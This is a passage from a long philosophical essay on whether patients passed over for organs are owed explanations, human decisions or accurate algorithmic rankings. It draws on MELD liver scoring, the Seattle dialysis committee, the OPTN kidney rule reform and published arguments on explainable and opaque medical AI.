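It makes little sense for a patient to plan around a score that favours the sickest, because she would have to get sicker to move up the list, for example by letting her kidneys fail. An explanation can still help her if a blood test is out of date or she qualifies for an exception score. But suppose her results are correct, she has no grounds for an exception and she will probably die before another suitable liver arrives.

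This patient gains much less from Vredenburgh's argument. Vredenburgh acknowledges that an explanation cannot overturn a decision if there is no way to appeal. She also thinks that when a good is very scarce, reducing the scarcity may be better than giving people elaborate advice on competing for it. She could reply that hospitals should explain every ranking because they don't know in advance which ones contain mistakes. That is a good reason for a general policy, but it gives this patient no claim once someone has checked her file and found no mistake.

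Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, give an autonomy argument that covers her better. They distinguish practical agency, the ability to act on one's values, from cognitive agency, the ability to understand one's situation and decide what to think of it. Their example is Carmen Arroyo, an American whose son Mikhail could not speak, walk or care for himself after an accident. She wanted him to move in with her. A screening company told her building's manager that Mikhail had a disqualifying criminal record, without saying what it was, and the manager turned him down. Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime.

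Arroyo learned the reason too late to act on it. Rubel and his co-authors think she had a claim to it anyway, because without it she could not make sense of what had happened to her family. They compare withholding such information to telling a kind lie, which may not change what someone does but still prevents her from seeing her life as it is.

A dying patient has at least as much reason to want to understand the decision. She may believe that she lost the liver because she used to drink, or because a doctor disliked her. If the man simply had a higher urgency score, knowing this could change how she thinks about the people treating her and about her own past. She needs much less detail for this than she would for an appeal.

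Rubel and colleagues add that the claim to an explanation is stronger when a system is presented as judging people on things they are responsible for. This makes an explanation more pressing when a hospital refuses to list a patient because of drinking or missed appointments than when a computer ranks her by her blood tests. Other considerations can also outweigh the claim. It is hard to see how it could justify forcing the information on a patient who would rather not have it, since the point is to let her decide how to understand her own life.

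### Trust after consent

Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, start from consent instead. They write mainly about companies that use personal data. When a customer agrees to this use, neither she nor the company can know everything a learning system will later do with her data, so the company is asking for her trust as well as her consent. She has good reason to give that trust only if the company is ready to account for what happens later.

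This gives people two claims after they have consented. Anyone the system harms or wrongs should get a remedial explanation, which identifies what went wrong and who must correct it. This explanation is part of a proper apology. Other people should be able to ask for an updating explanation so they can decide whether to keep trusting the company.

A transplant patient is in a similar position. She lets a hospital handle offers for her without knowing which livers it will decline, and an update on those decisions would help her judge whether her trust is justified. The argument is weaker for the national ranking, because the OPTN does not need each patient's consent to its formula, and Kim and Routledge accept that the right loses much of its basis where consent is unnecessary. The argument also does not easily cover someone who arrives unconscious.

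Kim and Routledge's proposal for explaining an individual result is more widely useful. In a simple model, each input has a weight, and multiplying that weight by the person's value for that input shows how much the input contributed to the result. They suggest reporting the five or ten largest contributions.

The original MELD formula shows a limit of this method. The clotting test, INR, added 6.58 points to the woman's score of 22, more than any other test. The man who received the liver had the same INR but scored 29 because his creatinine was twice hers. Creatinine added the fewest points to her score, so a list of the largest contributions would explain her score but could mislead her about why he went first.

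### The symmetry thesis

Philosophers who hold the "symmetry thesis" think that, in principle, people's claim to an explanation does not depend on whether a human or a machine made the decision. In their view, people have a claim to understand decisions that seriously affect their ability to form plans and act on their own reasons, provided that somebody is responsible for giving them the information. They think many people are mistaken in feeling that they have a special claim to an explanation when a machine makes a decision about them.

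They give two main arguments. The first is that no decision is purely a machine's, because people chose the data, set the thresholds and decided to use the system, so it is more accurate to call a decision "dominantly" automated or "dominantly" human. The second is that human decisions can be just as troubling. If an overworked doctor phones to say that you need heart surgery and hangs up without explaining why, you have the same complaint as someone who gets that news from an algorithm. They think machine decisions seem worse mainly because people usually understand each other better than they understand machines.

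The comparison with the doctor shows that humans owe explanations too, but not that machine decisions raise no further problem. Susienka could accept everything said about the rude doctor and still insist that a polite algorithm wrongs the patient. She could also object that the people behind the machine never considered this patient.

The thesis would also require hospitals to explain their surgeons' decisions. If a patient deserves to know why a future AI system ranked her second, she also deserves to know why her surgeon turned down a liver for her last month. A hospital that required explanations for its software's decisions but not for its surgeons' would have to justify the difference.

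Supporters of the thesis do not yet propose to leave explanation to machines. In 2022, they thought a medical chatbot that could give reasons as well as a doctor was possible in theory but still science fiction. Software has since become much better at producing fluent reasons. But they also pointed out that the duty to explain a system belongs to the people behind it, and better software does not change that.

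### An account of why the decision is correct

A more radical proposal is that patients and doctors need to understand why a machine's recommendation is correct, if it is, but not how the machine reached it. Its defenders imagine a system called Justifiable AI, in which an opaque model makes a recommendation and a second model, trained on medicine, moral philosophy and other relevant material, writes an argument for it. A human then decides whether to accept the recommendation.

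Most tools for explaining AI instead try to report which inputs led to the output, and these inputs may only be stand-ins for what matters. For example, a doctor might favour chemotherapy for a man with advanced cancer, while an AI system recommends palliative care, partly because the man belongs to a particular ethnic group. Telling him this would accurately describe how the system worked, but it would not help him decide and might lead him to reject the advice. The second model's explanation would instead be that chemotherapy would probably make eating unpleasant, and that he sees little point in a longer life without the meals he shares with his community.

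The obvious objection is that this is rationalization, because the second model starts from the recommendation and generates arguments for it, as a lawyer might. The defenders accept this description but deny that it makes the arguments worthless. They say that if an argument identifies a real reason, its origin does not matter. If the recommendation is wrong, any argument for it must contain a false claim, a bad inference or an omission, which an expert may notice. They think people are better at finding faults in other people's reasoning than in their own, which is why scientists use peer review.

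They also answer the worry that good arguments could hide discrimination. A bank's model might reject a Black applicant with a credit score of 680, in a letter stating that the bank requires 720, while accepting white applicants with the same score. Each letter would look reasonable alone. They propose auditing the letters together to check that the stated standards are consistent. People already judge human officials this way, since nobody can read an official's mind.

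Audits are a good safeguard for a bank's decisions, but they come too late for a liver patient who has died. An AI system could rank the same woman second in March because another patient needed a liver more urgently, and second again in April because another patient would gain more years of life. Each reason is defensible on its own, and neither she nor her surgeon would see the inconsistency unless they compared the two decisions.

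Justifiable AI may give patients and doctors what they need while the people who maintain the system still need to know how the model works. The Valencia students' model, LiveR, gave excessive weight to hepatitis C, and a persuasive written case for each match could have hidden that.

### Duties that fall on the people who use the system

In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (2023), the philosophers David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that decision-makers have "duties of consideration" to the people they decide about. These duties concern both what decision-makers know or believe and how they act on it. Using an opaque system can violate them, because the people relying on it may not know whether its output depends on things that should affect the decision. This problem arises before any explanation is given, and the philosophers consider it the deeper one.

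These duties fall on the hospital or the allocation network, since a model has no duties. Whoever chose to use the model still has to treat patients with proper care. A hospital that bought an opaque ranking model without checking what drove its results would have failed the woman with cirrhosis, even if the model ranked her correctly and a clear letter followed.

This sounds close to Susienka's view but seems to leave more room for automation. If a committee has tested a ranking system thoroughly and made sure patients' records are accurate, it may have given patients due consideration without discussing each of them. It is harder to settle how much individual attention the duties require, especially for a patient whose illness the score fits badly.

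### What the woman ranked second would hear

The accounts would lead to noticeably different letters. The table assumes the original MELD formula and a correct ranking unless it says otherwise.

| Account | What the hospital would tell her | Who or what could tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Vredenburgh | The sickest patients go first because they are most likely to die waiting. She scored 22 and the recipient scored 29. She can ask for a correction or an exception score. | An AI or human adviser, with human help for an appeal |
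| Rubel and colleagues | The ranking depended on medical urgency. Nobody judged her less deserving. | Apparently anyone or anything that informs her accurately |
| Kim and Routledge | What the hospital has done on her behalf since listing her. If a mistake cost her the liver, what went wrong and an apology. | Software for the update, but presumably a person for the apology |
| Symmetry thesis | Why she ranked second, and why her surgeon declined any earlier offers. | For now, the people responsible |
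| Justifiable AI | An argument that the man should have received the liver because he was more likely to die without it. | A second model, with a doctor checking its argument |
| Grant, Behrends and Basl | How the people in charge checked her record and made sure that the ranking depended on the right things. | Presumably someone who can speak for them |

The differences matter more when the record contains an error. Suppose a clerk typed the woman's creatinine as 1.5 when it was 3, and her true score was 29, the same as the man's. Given the same record, the second model in Justifiable AI would generate a persuasive argument from a false number. Vredenburgh's letter would give the woman a chance to catch the error if it included the test results behind her score. The duties of consideration would require the hospital to look for such errors before anyone received the liver.

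### A reason that nobody holds

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) argues that the explanations people want are difficult, perhaps impossible, to get from automated systems. In a passage quoted on downes.ca, she writes that asking for the reasons behind a decision treats its source "as a rational being". On this view, an automated system is not such a being and has no reasons to give.

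A serious problem for Justifiable AI is that patients could receive reasons that nobody holds. The woman who was passed over for a liver asks why, and receives a letter with a sound argument that the man needed it more. But the model that ranked the patients had no reasons, and the second model only composed the argument. If no member of staff has thought about the argument either, nobody holds it. She cannot ask its author to think again, or blame anybody for believing it if it is a bad one.

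One reply is that a reason can support a decision whoever states it. If the man was more likely to die soon, that fact counted in favour of giving him the liver even if nobody had noticed it. The woman can examine the argument herself, and that may be enough if she only wants to know whether she should have received the liver.

If the patient wants someone to answer to her, she needs a person, but that person need not have had the reason in mind when the computer ranked her. The membership of the OPTN's liver committee changes over time, and a new member who studies the policy and agrees with it can defend it as sincerely as the people who wrote it. A surgeon who checks the second model's argument and agrees with it can defend it just as sincerely.

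This reply works, but it makes the position more modest, because a human still has to adopt the reason that software writes and delivers, preferably before the liver goes to someone else. A surgeon who first reads the reason after a complaint has an obvious motive to find it convincing. A published score meets this requirement easily, because the committee adopted the main reason, that the sickest should go first, long before the patient fell ill. If an opaque model produced a new argument for every ranking, someone would have to read and judge each one in the few hours before the organ became unusable.

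## The view that patients are owed the best decision, whoever makes it

On this view, patients are owed above all the most accurate and fair allocation available, whether a surgeon or a computer produces it. A donated organ does not keep for long, and requiring a person to decide or check every ranking may lead a hospital to make worse decisions. Supporters of this view think that any patients who die as a result have the strongest complaint.

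### Lives lost to a worse process

Like Susienka's, this argument starts from the belief that all people, and so all patients on the waiting list, have equal moral worth. Because organs are scarce, some patients die under a less accurate process who would have lived under a more accurate one. Each of them had at least as strong an interest in staying alive as the woman with cirrhosis has in knowing that a human considered her case. If the people running the list choose the less accurate process for her sake, they treat those patients' lives as worth less than her wish for a human decision.

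These patients are easy to overlook. The woman is identifiable and can question her surgeon, but nobody can tell which of the patients who died would have lived under the other process, so nobody complains on their behalf.

Suppose a network allocates 1,000 organs, and 92 percent of recipients are alive a year later if an AI system chooses them, compared with 90 percent if surgeons do. Then 20 more recipients would die within the year if surgeons chose. The table shows how that number changes as the gap in survival rates narrows.

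| Gap in one-year survival | Extra deaths per 1,000 transplants | Transplants needed under each process to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 20 | about 3,200 |
| 1 point | 10 | about 13,500 |
| 0.5 points | 5 | about 55,000 |
| 0.1 points | 1 | about 1.4 million |

The last column assumes that 90 percent of recipients survive under the human-led process. It also assumes that researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap and accept a 5 percent risk of reporting one that isn't there.

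Twenty deaths are hard to justify to the people who would die. With a gap of 0.1 percentage points, each recipient's risk of dying within the year rises by one in a thousand, and a patient might reasonably accept that to have a person decide. But she would also be accepting it for everyone else on the list, and some of them might refuse. Probably no one would know about so small a gap, since detecting it would take far more transplants than there are people on the American kidney list. Even a two-point gap would probably be too small to detect in a trial with 1,000 transplants under each process.

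If there is no gap, the argument gives no reason to prefer the machine, and if surgeons do better, it favours surgeons.

The example so far includes only recipients. Suppose another 1,000 patients never get an organ, and the AI system achieved its higher survival rate by choosing healthier recipients. If 330 of the patients left waiting die under the AI system and 300 die under the surgeons, adding the deaths among recipients brings the totals to 410 under the AI system and 400 under the surgeons. The surgeons' process then saves ten more lives, despite its lower survival rate among recipients.

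The argument also gives little reason to oppose a human explanation given afterwards, since that does not change who got the liver. Requiring an explanation could lead to more deaths if hospitals had to replace an accurate opaque model with a less accurate one that people could follow, or if staff had to write the explanation before they could use the organ.

### The surgeon woken at 3 a.m.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a transplant surgeon whose hospital woke him at 3 a.m. after a kidney donor died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would receive the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts and presumably liked some patients more than others. An ethics committee meeting in the daytime would do better, but the two philosophers point out that such committees rarely have time to review everything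 and can fall into groupthink.

One proposal is to use AI to predict what people would decide in better conditions. It draws on ideal observer theory, which holds, roughly, that we are justified in thinking an act wrong if and only if informed, rational and impartial observers would disapprove of it. Researchers would use surveys and experiments to find out which facts about patients people consider morally relevant, and machine learning to predict their judgments from those facts. The aim is to correct for ignorance, confusion and bias by people's own standards. A surgeon making a decision at 3 a.m. could then consult a prediction of what he would decide if he were rested and had the charts in front of him.

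This one anecdote cannot show how often tired surgeons choose badly. American surgeons now mainly decide whether to accept an offer, but they may also have to do that at night, with the same gaps in what they know.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think patients are owed reasons as well as good predictions. They reject models that find their own categories in the data, partly because such models cannot yield reasons that people would recognize. Where lives are at stake, they write, people "deserve to know why the AI decided against them". Their proposal aims to improve decisions while still giving patients the reasons for them.

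*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* similarly observes that doctors' decisions to admit patients to intensive care often involve intuition or implicit bias. This general observation does not show how often bias changes who gets a bed.

### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Researchers have measured human inconsistency more closely in the courts. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, treats the American federal sentencing guidelines as a very simple algorithm. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that judges did not have to follow them. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. This is a warning about discretion in general, but sentencing offenders is a different job from assessing organs.

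Susienka cites Huq as a supporter of a right to a human decision, but Huq's article argues against one. Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review, also reads Huq as finding every justification for the right inadequate.

People design every model and choose its data, so some human involvement is guaranteed. Huq therefore concludes that a right to a human decision is meaningful only if it requires human judgment after the machine has classified someone. He considers whether such a right would make decisions more accurate, let people take part and give their reasons, ensure that the state treats them as individuals, or prevent wider harms such as a growing imbalance of power. In his view, none of these justifies a general right. On dignity, he suggests that some people may find it less humiliating to be assessed by a machine than by a powerful stranger.

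The case of Catherine Taylor is difficult for Huq. An automated background check wrongly flagged Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she lost federal housing assistance as a result. The mistake came to light only because one person investigated. Huq replies that people whom the machine had classified correctly would also use a right of appeal to a human, and that the reviewer would believe some of them. His 2021 Psyche essay, *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong?*, gives the example of wealthy parents who get their children's deservedly low grades raised. On an organ list, each undeserved successful appeal would move another patient down.

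Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. He uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians, who call a model calibrated when its predicted risks match what happens, so that about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted 20 percent risk of death die. At a minimum, Huq's model must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards of performance. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality. The right would entitle a person to a decision by a model that meets these standards, but not to a correct result in her own case.

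By this standard, women had a valid complaint against the older liver scores that understated their risk, and the remedy was a better formula for everyone. The standard helps a woman less if a clerk mistyped her creatinine level, because even a well-calibrated system makes some mistakes. Huq allows audits and some checking of results, and he could consistently let her correct the number. The correction would give her no unfair advantage, and it is different from asking a surgeon to overrule the formula.

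Huq also limits what machines should decide. He excludes ethical judgments, and he thinks most machine-learning models handle cause and effect poorly. He cites a study of hip replacements in which a model could identify patients who would live long enough to benefit, but not how much the operation would improve each patient's life. Huq thought researchers might overcome this limitation within a decade. Allocating livers by urgency mainly requires predicting who will die soon. Allocating them by benefit requires comparing how long a patient would live with and without a transplant, and nobody can observe both.

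His article covers government decisions, and much of its evidence comes from criminal justice. It gives good reason to doubt that adding a human always helps, but it cannot show that current models choose organ recipients better than today's scoring systems and surgeons do.

### Relying on treatments nobody understands

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, defends the use of accurate models that nobody can explain. By one traditional standard, a computer system that gives expert advice, or the expert using it, should be able to trace each recommendation to known causes and accepted principles. London argues that doctors often can't meet this standard themselves.

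*Black-box assisted medical decisions* recounts London's examples, which include aspirin and lithium. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still cannot explain why lithium stabilizes mood. Other treatments had a plausible theory behind them but did not work. London therefore trusts rigorous testing more than theory. According to *The Deception of Certainty*, he also compares opaque models to doctors' own judgments, which other people often cannot inspect.

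One difficulty with the comparison to drugs is that a drug tested in one place usually works in another. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review, includes the objection that a model can perform much worse even at another hospital in the same city, because the patients or the data differ. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* adds that only specialists may operate radiography machines, because somebody has to understand how they can fail. On this argument, how well people need to understand a tool depends on what could go wrong with it.

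These objections apply to medical AI in general, and allocation raises a further one. *"Just" accuracy?* accepts much of London's argument about uncertainty in medicine but argues that fair procedures for allocating medical resources require explainability. A patient who takes lithium does not deprive anyone else of treatment, but when an allocation model gives an organ to one patient, another who needed it goes without. That second patient can accept that the model predicts deaths accurately and still ask whether it ranked her by factors that ought to count.

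London's supporters could answer that researchers can test a model for fairness as well as accuracy. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, agree that researchers could in principle do this without seeing how the model works, by comparing a large set of its recommendations with existing data. But they think transparency also helps doctors learn. In their example, a doctor plans one treatment and a transparent model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates, finds a genetic risk she had overlooked and changes her mind. They also cite research on cardiac arrest in which a model linked creatinine to how well patients did on a form of life support, and researchers then built a new score that included creatinine.

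Hospitals may not have to choose between accuracy and explanation, because an explanation can improve later decisions. But it can also make them worse. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* reports that clinicians seem less able to spot and correct a model's major errors when the model emphasizes explainability, perhaps because they become overconfident. Lim and colleagues treat transparency as one benefit to weigh against others, including greater accuracy.

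### The red sports car

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) use an opaque model that allocates organs as a test case and conclude that explaining the model is neither necessary nor sufficient for using it ethically.

Some supporters of this view cite paracetamol to argue that an explanation is not necessary. Scientists still don't fully understand how the drug relieves pain, but people trust it because they trust the institutions that test and approve drugs. These supporters think an important question about an organ allocation model is whether the resulting distribution of organs is morally acceptable, and that explaining how the model works cannot answer that question.

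In one thought experiment, meant to show that transparency is not sufficient for trust, a simple, transparent formula weighs all the right factors but reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Everyone can understand this rule, which is why they distrust it.

They also imagine a queue of 100 kidney patients. Half are Black, in their twenties and otherwise healthy, and half are white, in their fifties and in poor health. The model ranks all the white patients first and Tom, a Black patient, 57th. An accurate report of the calculation would not make this ranking acceptable. Tom needs a justification, which might concern his need for a kidney, his chance of a successful transplant and how long he would live afterwards. The justification might also rule out using race, whatever the consequences.

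Babic and colleagues therefore support only part of the best-decision view. They think a reliable model can be trustworthy without being understandable, but only if people can justify its results. They suggest that someone refused scarce medical care might have a right to that justification, and that giving it could be a way of respecting the person even if it changed nothing. Unlike the supporters of Justifiable AI, they doubt that a machine should write the justification, because facts alone cannot settle which moral principle should take priority.

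People can object to the sports car rule because they can read it. An opaque model could impose the same penalty undetected for years, since nobody would think to compare patients by the cars they drive. Audits of outcomes mostly find the kinds of unfairness that auditors look for. Babic and colleagues do favour simple, readable models where developers can build them. Organ allocation may be one such case, because MELD already predicts deaths well from a few blood tests.

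### Whether better predictions would save lives

Recent transplant evidence does not establish a gap like the one in the invented example. On past records, the heart score proposed in the 2026 study identified urgent patients better than the current system did. Whether it would save lives also depends on how those sicker patients fare after surgery and what happens to the patients they displace.

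Past records have other limits. They show how transplants turned out for the patients surgeons accepted, but much less about how the patients they refused would have done. Treatments also change, as the Valencia students found, and surgeons' behaviour may change too. If surgeons turn down more of the offers generated by a new model, some of its predicted benefit will disappear.

A fair trial would compare survival across the whole waiting list while hospitals used each process, and the earlier calculation suggests it would need thousands of transplants. Until that trial is done, better prediction is a reason to run it, but not enough to show that requiring a surgeon to decide causes more deaths.

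Even a proven improvement could reduce trust. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) considers AI predictions about whether further treatment would be futile. It suggests that greater accuracy might make up for a lack of transparency, but it also cites research showing that disputes often arise because doctors are unclear about why they are stopping treatment. A family may not know whether treatment has no chance of working or whether someone else needs the bed, and they can't learn this from a more accurate prediction.

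### What counts as the best decision

Calling a decision "best" also requires saying what it is best at achieving. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated systems often rely too much on what can be quantified, and that this changes the decision itself. One-year survival is easy to count, so it is tempting to use as a model's goal. It is harder to put a number on what a few more months would mean to a patient with young children, or on how unfair it is to pass over someone who has waited for years.

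The problem remains even if everyone agrees to count only years of life. Suppose one patient would die within a month without a liver transplant and live five years with one, while another would live one year without a transplant and 15 years with one. A rule based on urgency favours the first patient, but a rule based on years gained favours the second, who would gain 14 years while the first would gain about five.

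If the rule counts only the first five years after the decision, the first patient still gains nearly five years but the second gains only four, so the order reverses. Critics say a choice like this puts younger patients at a disadvantage under the British liver score. All three rules use the same predictions, so the accuracy of those predictions is no reason to prefer one rule over another.

Supporters of the best-decision view can accept this by letting people choose the goal and asking only that the most accurate method be used to pursue it, which fits Huq's exclusion of ethical judgments. But the second patient could lose the liver because somebody decided to stop counting after five years, and she can reasonably ask who decided that and why.

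## The view that institutions must justify the rule to the public

Some philosophers and health-policy scholars would say that this patient was right to ask her question and asked the right people. They think the body that chose the five-year limit owes the main explanation to everyone who may one day need a liver. Once that body has justified the rule in public, an individual patient can demand that staff apply it to her correctly and that somebody hear her appeal.

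### The Seattle committee

In 1960 a Seattle physician, Belding Scribner, invented a U-shaped tube that stayed in a patient's forearm so that staff could repeatedly connect the patient to an artificial kidney. The treatment, dialysis, kept people with kidney failure alive, but it cost $15,000 a year per patient, and the city's new kidney centre planned to treat only ten people in its trial. The county medical society appointed a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon to choose the ten. Alexander (1962), a reporter for *Life* magazine, interviewed all seven members.

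Doctors first screened out medically unsuitable candidates and advised the committee to exclude children and anyone over 45. The committee also excluded people from outside Washington state, because the state's taxpayers had helped pay for the research. It then listed the factors it would consider, including sex, marital status, number of dependants, income, net worth, emotional stability, education and occupation, but did not weight them. In a meeting that Alexander reconstructed from members' memories, the surgeon took one man's church work as a sign of moral strength, and the labour leader compared two wives' chances of remarrying if their husbands died.

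Ross (2012), in *God Panels and the History of Hemodialysis in America*, writes that the committee made "social worth", a patient's expected contribution to society, its main criterion. Alexander's interviews suggest that the members agreed less than that. The lawyer believed in the criterion but doubted that he would put a great composer ahead of a mother of six. The labour leader said that a man's job, education and wealth meant nothing to him, and looked for willpower and religion. The members did not share a rule, so they could hardly have published one.

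The committee members kept their own names secret and asked not to be told the patients' names. The minister on the committee said that if he ever met a man he had voted against, "I would tell him my reasons," but the committee's secrecy made such a meeting very unlikely.

The committee met part of Susienka's demand, because human beings who could themselves have developed kidney disease considered each candidate individually, and several found it agonizing. But nobody took public responsibility for the decisions or explained them to the rejected patients. The Seattle case shows how little human judgment alone protects patients, but it does not refute Susienka, who also wants the decision-maker to communicate the decision.

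The Los Angeles Times' *Questions of Life and Death* reports that in 1963 a rejected patient, an Asian American man over the age limit, came to a committee meeting with his lawyer. John Darrah, the minister, recalled that the members were so shaken that they bent the rule and accepted him. Meeting him made them see him as a person, as Susienka would hope. The meeting did not help other patients over 45, who had no way of knowing that the committee would make exceptions.

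Federal funding, rather than a fairer committee, eventually ended the selection. In 1972 Congress extended Medicare to people with chronic kidney failure, in a provision that covered more than 90 percent of the population. Ross presents this as a response to events in Seattle. In *Origins of the Medicare Kidney Disease Entitlement*, Rettig (1991) gives more weight to the growing number of clinics and patients and to lobbying by the National Kidney Foundation. He also found that key congressional staff had never heard of a 1967 expert report that made much the same recommendation. About 10,000 Americans were on dialysis when the law passed. By 2008, according to Ross, there were 382,000, at a cost of $39.5 billion.

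Congress could pay for more dialysis machines, but it can't buy more livers. Somebody still has to decide who goes first.

### Daniels and Sabin's four conditions

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin start from the fact that reasonable people disagree about how to ration care, and that no theory of justice has settled the matter. They therefore describe a fair way to decide, which they call "accountability for reasonableness". Heinrichs (2023) sets out its four conditions in *Hammer or Measuring Tape?*.

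The publicity condition requires institutions to make public their decisions to limit care and the reasons for them. Seattle's committee did not meet this condition, but the OPTN largely does for livers, since anyone can read the MELD formula and the OPTN committee's argument for it.

The relevance condition requires the reasons to rest on evidence and principles that fair-minded people would accept as relevant if they were looking for terms they could justify to one another. A patient who would rather rank people by expected benefit can still accept the risk of dying soon as a relevant reason, but she would find it harder to accept churchgoing as one.

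The third condition, appeals and revision, requires a way for people to dispute decisions and for the institution to change its policy when new evidence or arguments appear. Liver patients can request an exception score, and the OPTN revised the formula when evidence showed that it understated women's risk.

Finally, someone must enforce the other three conditions, through either public regulation or a voluntary scheme. Without enforcement, a hospital could publish an appeals procedure and ignore every appeal.

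Heinrichs reports two objections to the relevance condition. Alex Friedman points out that people who agree on which reasons are relevant may disagree just as deeply about how much weight each deserves. Urgency and benefit are both relevant to allocating a liver, and the condition does not determine which should take priority. Gabriele Badano objects that the condition allows institutions to add up benefits across patients, so many small gains could outweigh one person's life. He would allow only principles that nobody could reject if everyone were seeking principles that all could accept. This stricter test protects individuals better but is hard to apply to organs, because any rule will leave somebody to die who would have lived under another.

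### Rewriting the American kidney rule

Between about 2004 and 2014, the OPTN rewrote its rule for allocating kidneys from dead donors. David Robinson, a researcher who studied the documents and interviewed participants, described the process in a talk hosted by Data & Society, a research institute. The old rule often gave young patients kidneys that would soon wear out and older patients kidneys that would outlast them.

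The first serious proposal was to maximize the years of life gained from the available kidneys. In February 2007, hundreds of surgeons, nurses, patients and donors met in Dallas to discuss it. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, told them that the proposal would punish him for having looked after himself. Because he had stayed well for so long, he would be older when he needed a transplant and would therefore gain fewer years from it. His daughters had inherited the disease and would face the same penalty.

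A separate organization, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, simulated the proposal's effects. In the simulation, the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties tripled, and the share going to people over 50 fell by about half. The OPTN's committees dropped the proposal.

The next proposal would have given the best 20 percent of kidneys to the youngest and healthiest candidates, and matched the other 80 percent to recipients by age. Each patient would have kept roughly the same chance of a transplant. The committees rejected this too, because they thought age-matching was discriminatory.

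The rule that took effect on 4 December 2014 dropped the age-matching and ranked patients for most kidneys mainly by waiting time. It also counted waiting time from the start of dialysis rather than from the day a hospital listed the patient. People with poor access to health care often join the list late, and the old rule had given them no credit for the time they had already spent on dialysis. Robinson reports that racial differences in the chance of a transplant narrowed greatly afterwards.

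He describes "earned, mutual acquiescence", in which people who had argued for years were ready to accept a compromise they had helped to make, though he does not claim that everybody agreed. Some of that acceptance may have been exhaustion, which justifies a rule less well than agreement does. But the process let a patient change the rule by giving a reason that the experts had not taken seriously enough.

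Robinson also found hardly any discussion of geography in thousands of pages from a decade of public deliberation, although the registry's analysis showed that where patients lived affected their chances more than any other factor that should have been irrelevant. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New York patient who needed a lung, sued because a lung from nearby New Jersey could go to someone farther away inside the New Jersey zone. Less than a week later, the OPTN replaced the zones for lungs, which the deliberation had left unchanged, with circles around the donor's hospital.

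### Measuring a rule's effects

Heinrichs argues that the relevance condition has a gap, because a rule can disadvantage a group even if it never mentions that group and every factor in it is medically relevant. An earlier American kidney policy, for example, favoured close tissue matches because they help a transplant last. Most donors were white, and tissue types differ between populations, so Black patients received fewer kidneys. Fair-minded people could have approved every reason for that policy without noticing this effect. The older liver scores similarly disadvantaged women because they used creatinine.

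Machine learning makes such effects more likely, because even when developers remove race and sex from the data, a model can infer them from what remains. Heinrichs would therefore amend the relevance condition to require institutions to measure how a rule affects different groups. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong would add to the publicity condition a duty to tell people, in plain language, which groups an algorithm will affect and how.

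Heinrichs also thinks AI can help with the measuring. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a model that selected patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same past costs. The model was a bad way to choose patients, but studying it revealed an inequality in earlier care and its size. An allocation network could likewise use a model to test a proposed rule without letting the model rank anybody.

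The kidney simulations did this for age, though like any audit they depended on someone thinking to look. Heinrichs also accepts that measurement cannot show which differences are unjust.

### Whether an opaque model can satisfy the public

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argues that hospitals and governments must be able to explain algorithmic decisions that affect people's vital interests. He relies on "public reason", John Rawls's idea that those who hold political power must justify its use with reasons that citizens with different beliefs can accept.

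Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, replies that this argument can be read in two ways and that neither supports a ban on opaque models. On the first reading, citizens must know how a model works, which is more than public reason has ever required in medicine, where regulators approve drugs that nobody fully understands. On the second, officials must give good reasons for allowing a model, which they can do for an opaque one by publishing trials, audits and costs. He explicitly says that opaque AI can meet Daniels and Sabin's four conditions, even in rationing.

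Da Silva is persuasive about the decision to adopt a tool, but a model's accurate predictions do not show that it ranked patients by factors fair-minded people would accept as relevant. The woman with cirrhosis also could not appeal against a factor that nobody knew the model was using.

Da Silva imagines a thoroughly tested model that outperforms doctors, and an audit that finds odd factors behind its recommendations. He would investigate further but keep using the model. That seems right for a tool that recommends treatments for depression, one of his examples, since the patient benefits if the advice works. But if the tool allocated livers and the odd factor was a red sports car, the network should stop using it at once. He concludes by defending "at least low-risk" opaque AI, and ranking people for livers is not low-risk. His argument fits better where a published rule puts the most urgent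 patients first and a tested model only estimates each patient's urgency.

### Why the public, and not only the patient

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, explains why people unconnected to a decision should be able to demand an explanation of it. Some people now use computer systems to govern others, by which he means setting and enforcing an institution's rules. Even if they govern wisely, they have power over people who are supposed to be their equals. That power is acceptable only if they use it for good ends, follow proper procedures and have the public's authorization.

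Lazar argues that citizens must be able to see what they authorize. He imagines a town that secretly picks 100 residents to enforce its litter laws and keeps no record of the choice. When one of them orders you to pick up some litter, you cannot tell whether he has any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any. He infers that a competent citizen must be able to find out whether those who govern her do so properly. Eggert considered a similar democratic argument for a right to a human decision, but Lazar uses his to demand explanations.

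Lazar thinks it is not enough for officials to justify the result, because that leaves out how they reached it and whether they were entitled to. He wants officials to show which rules they applied, what evidence they used, whether they treated like cases alike and which people made the important choices. He does not ask for the technical details of a model.

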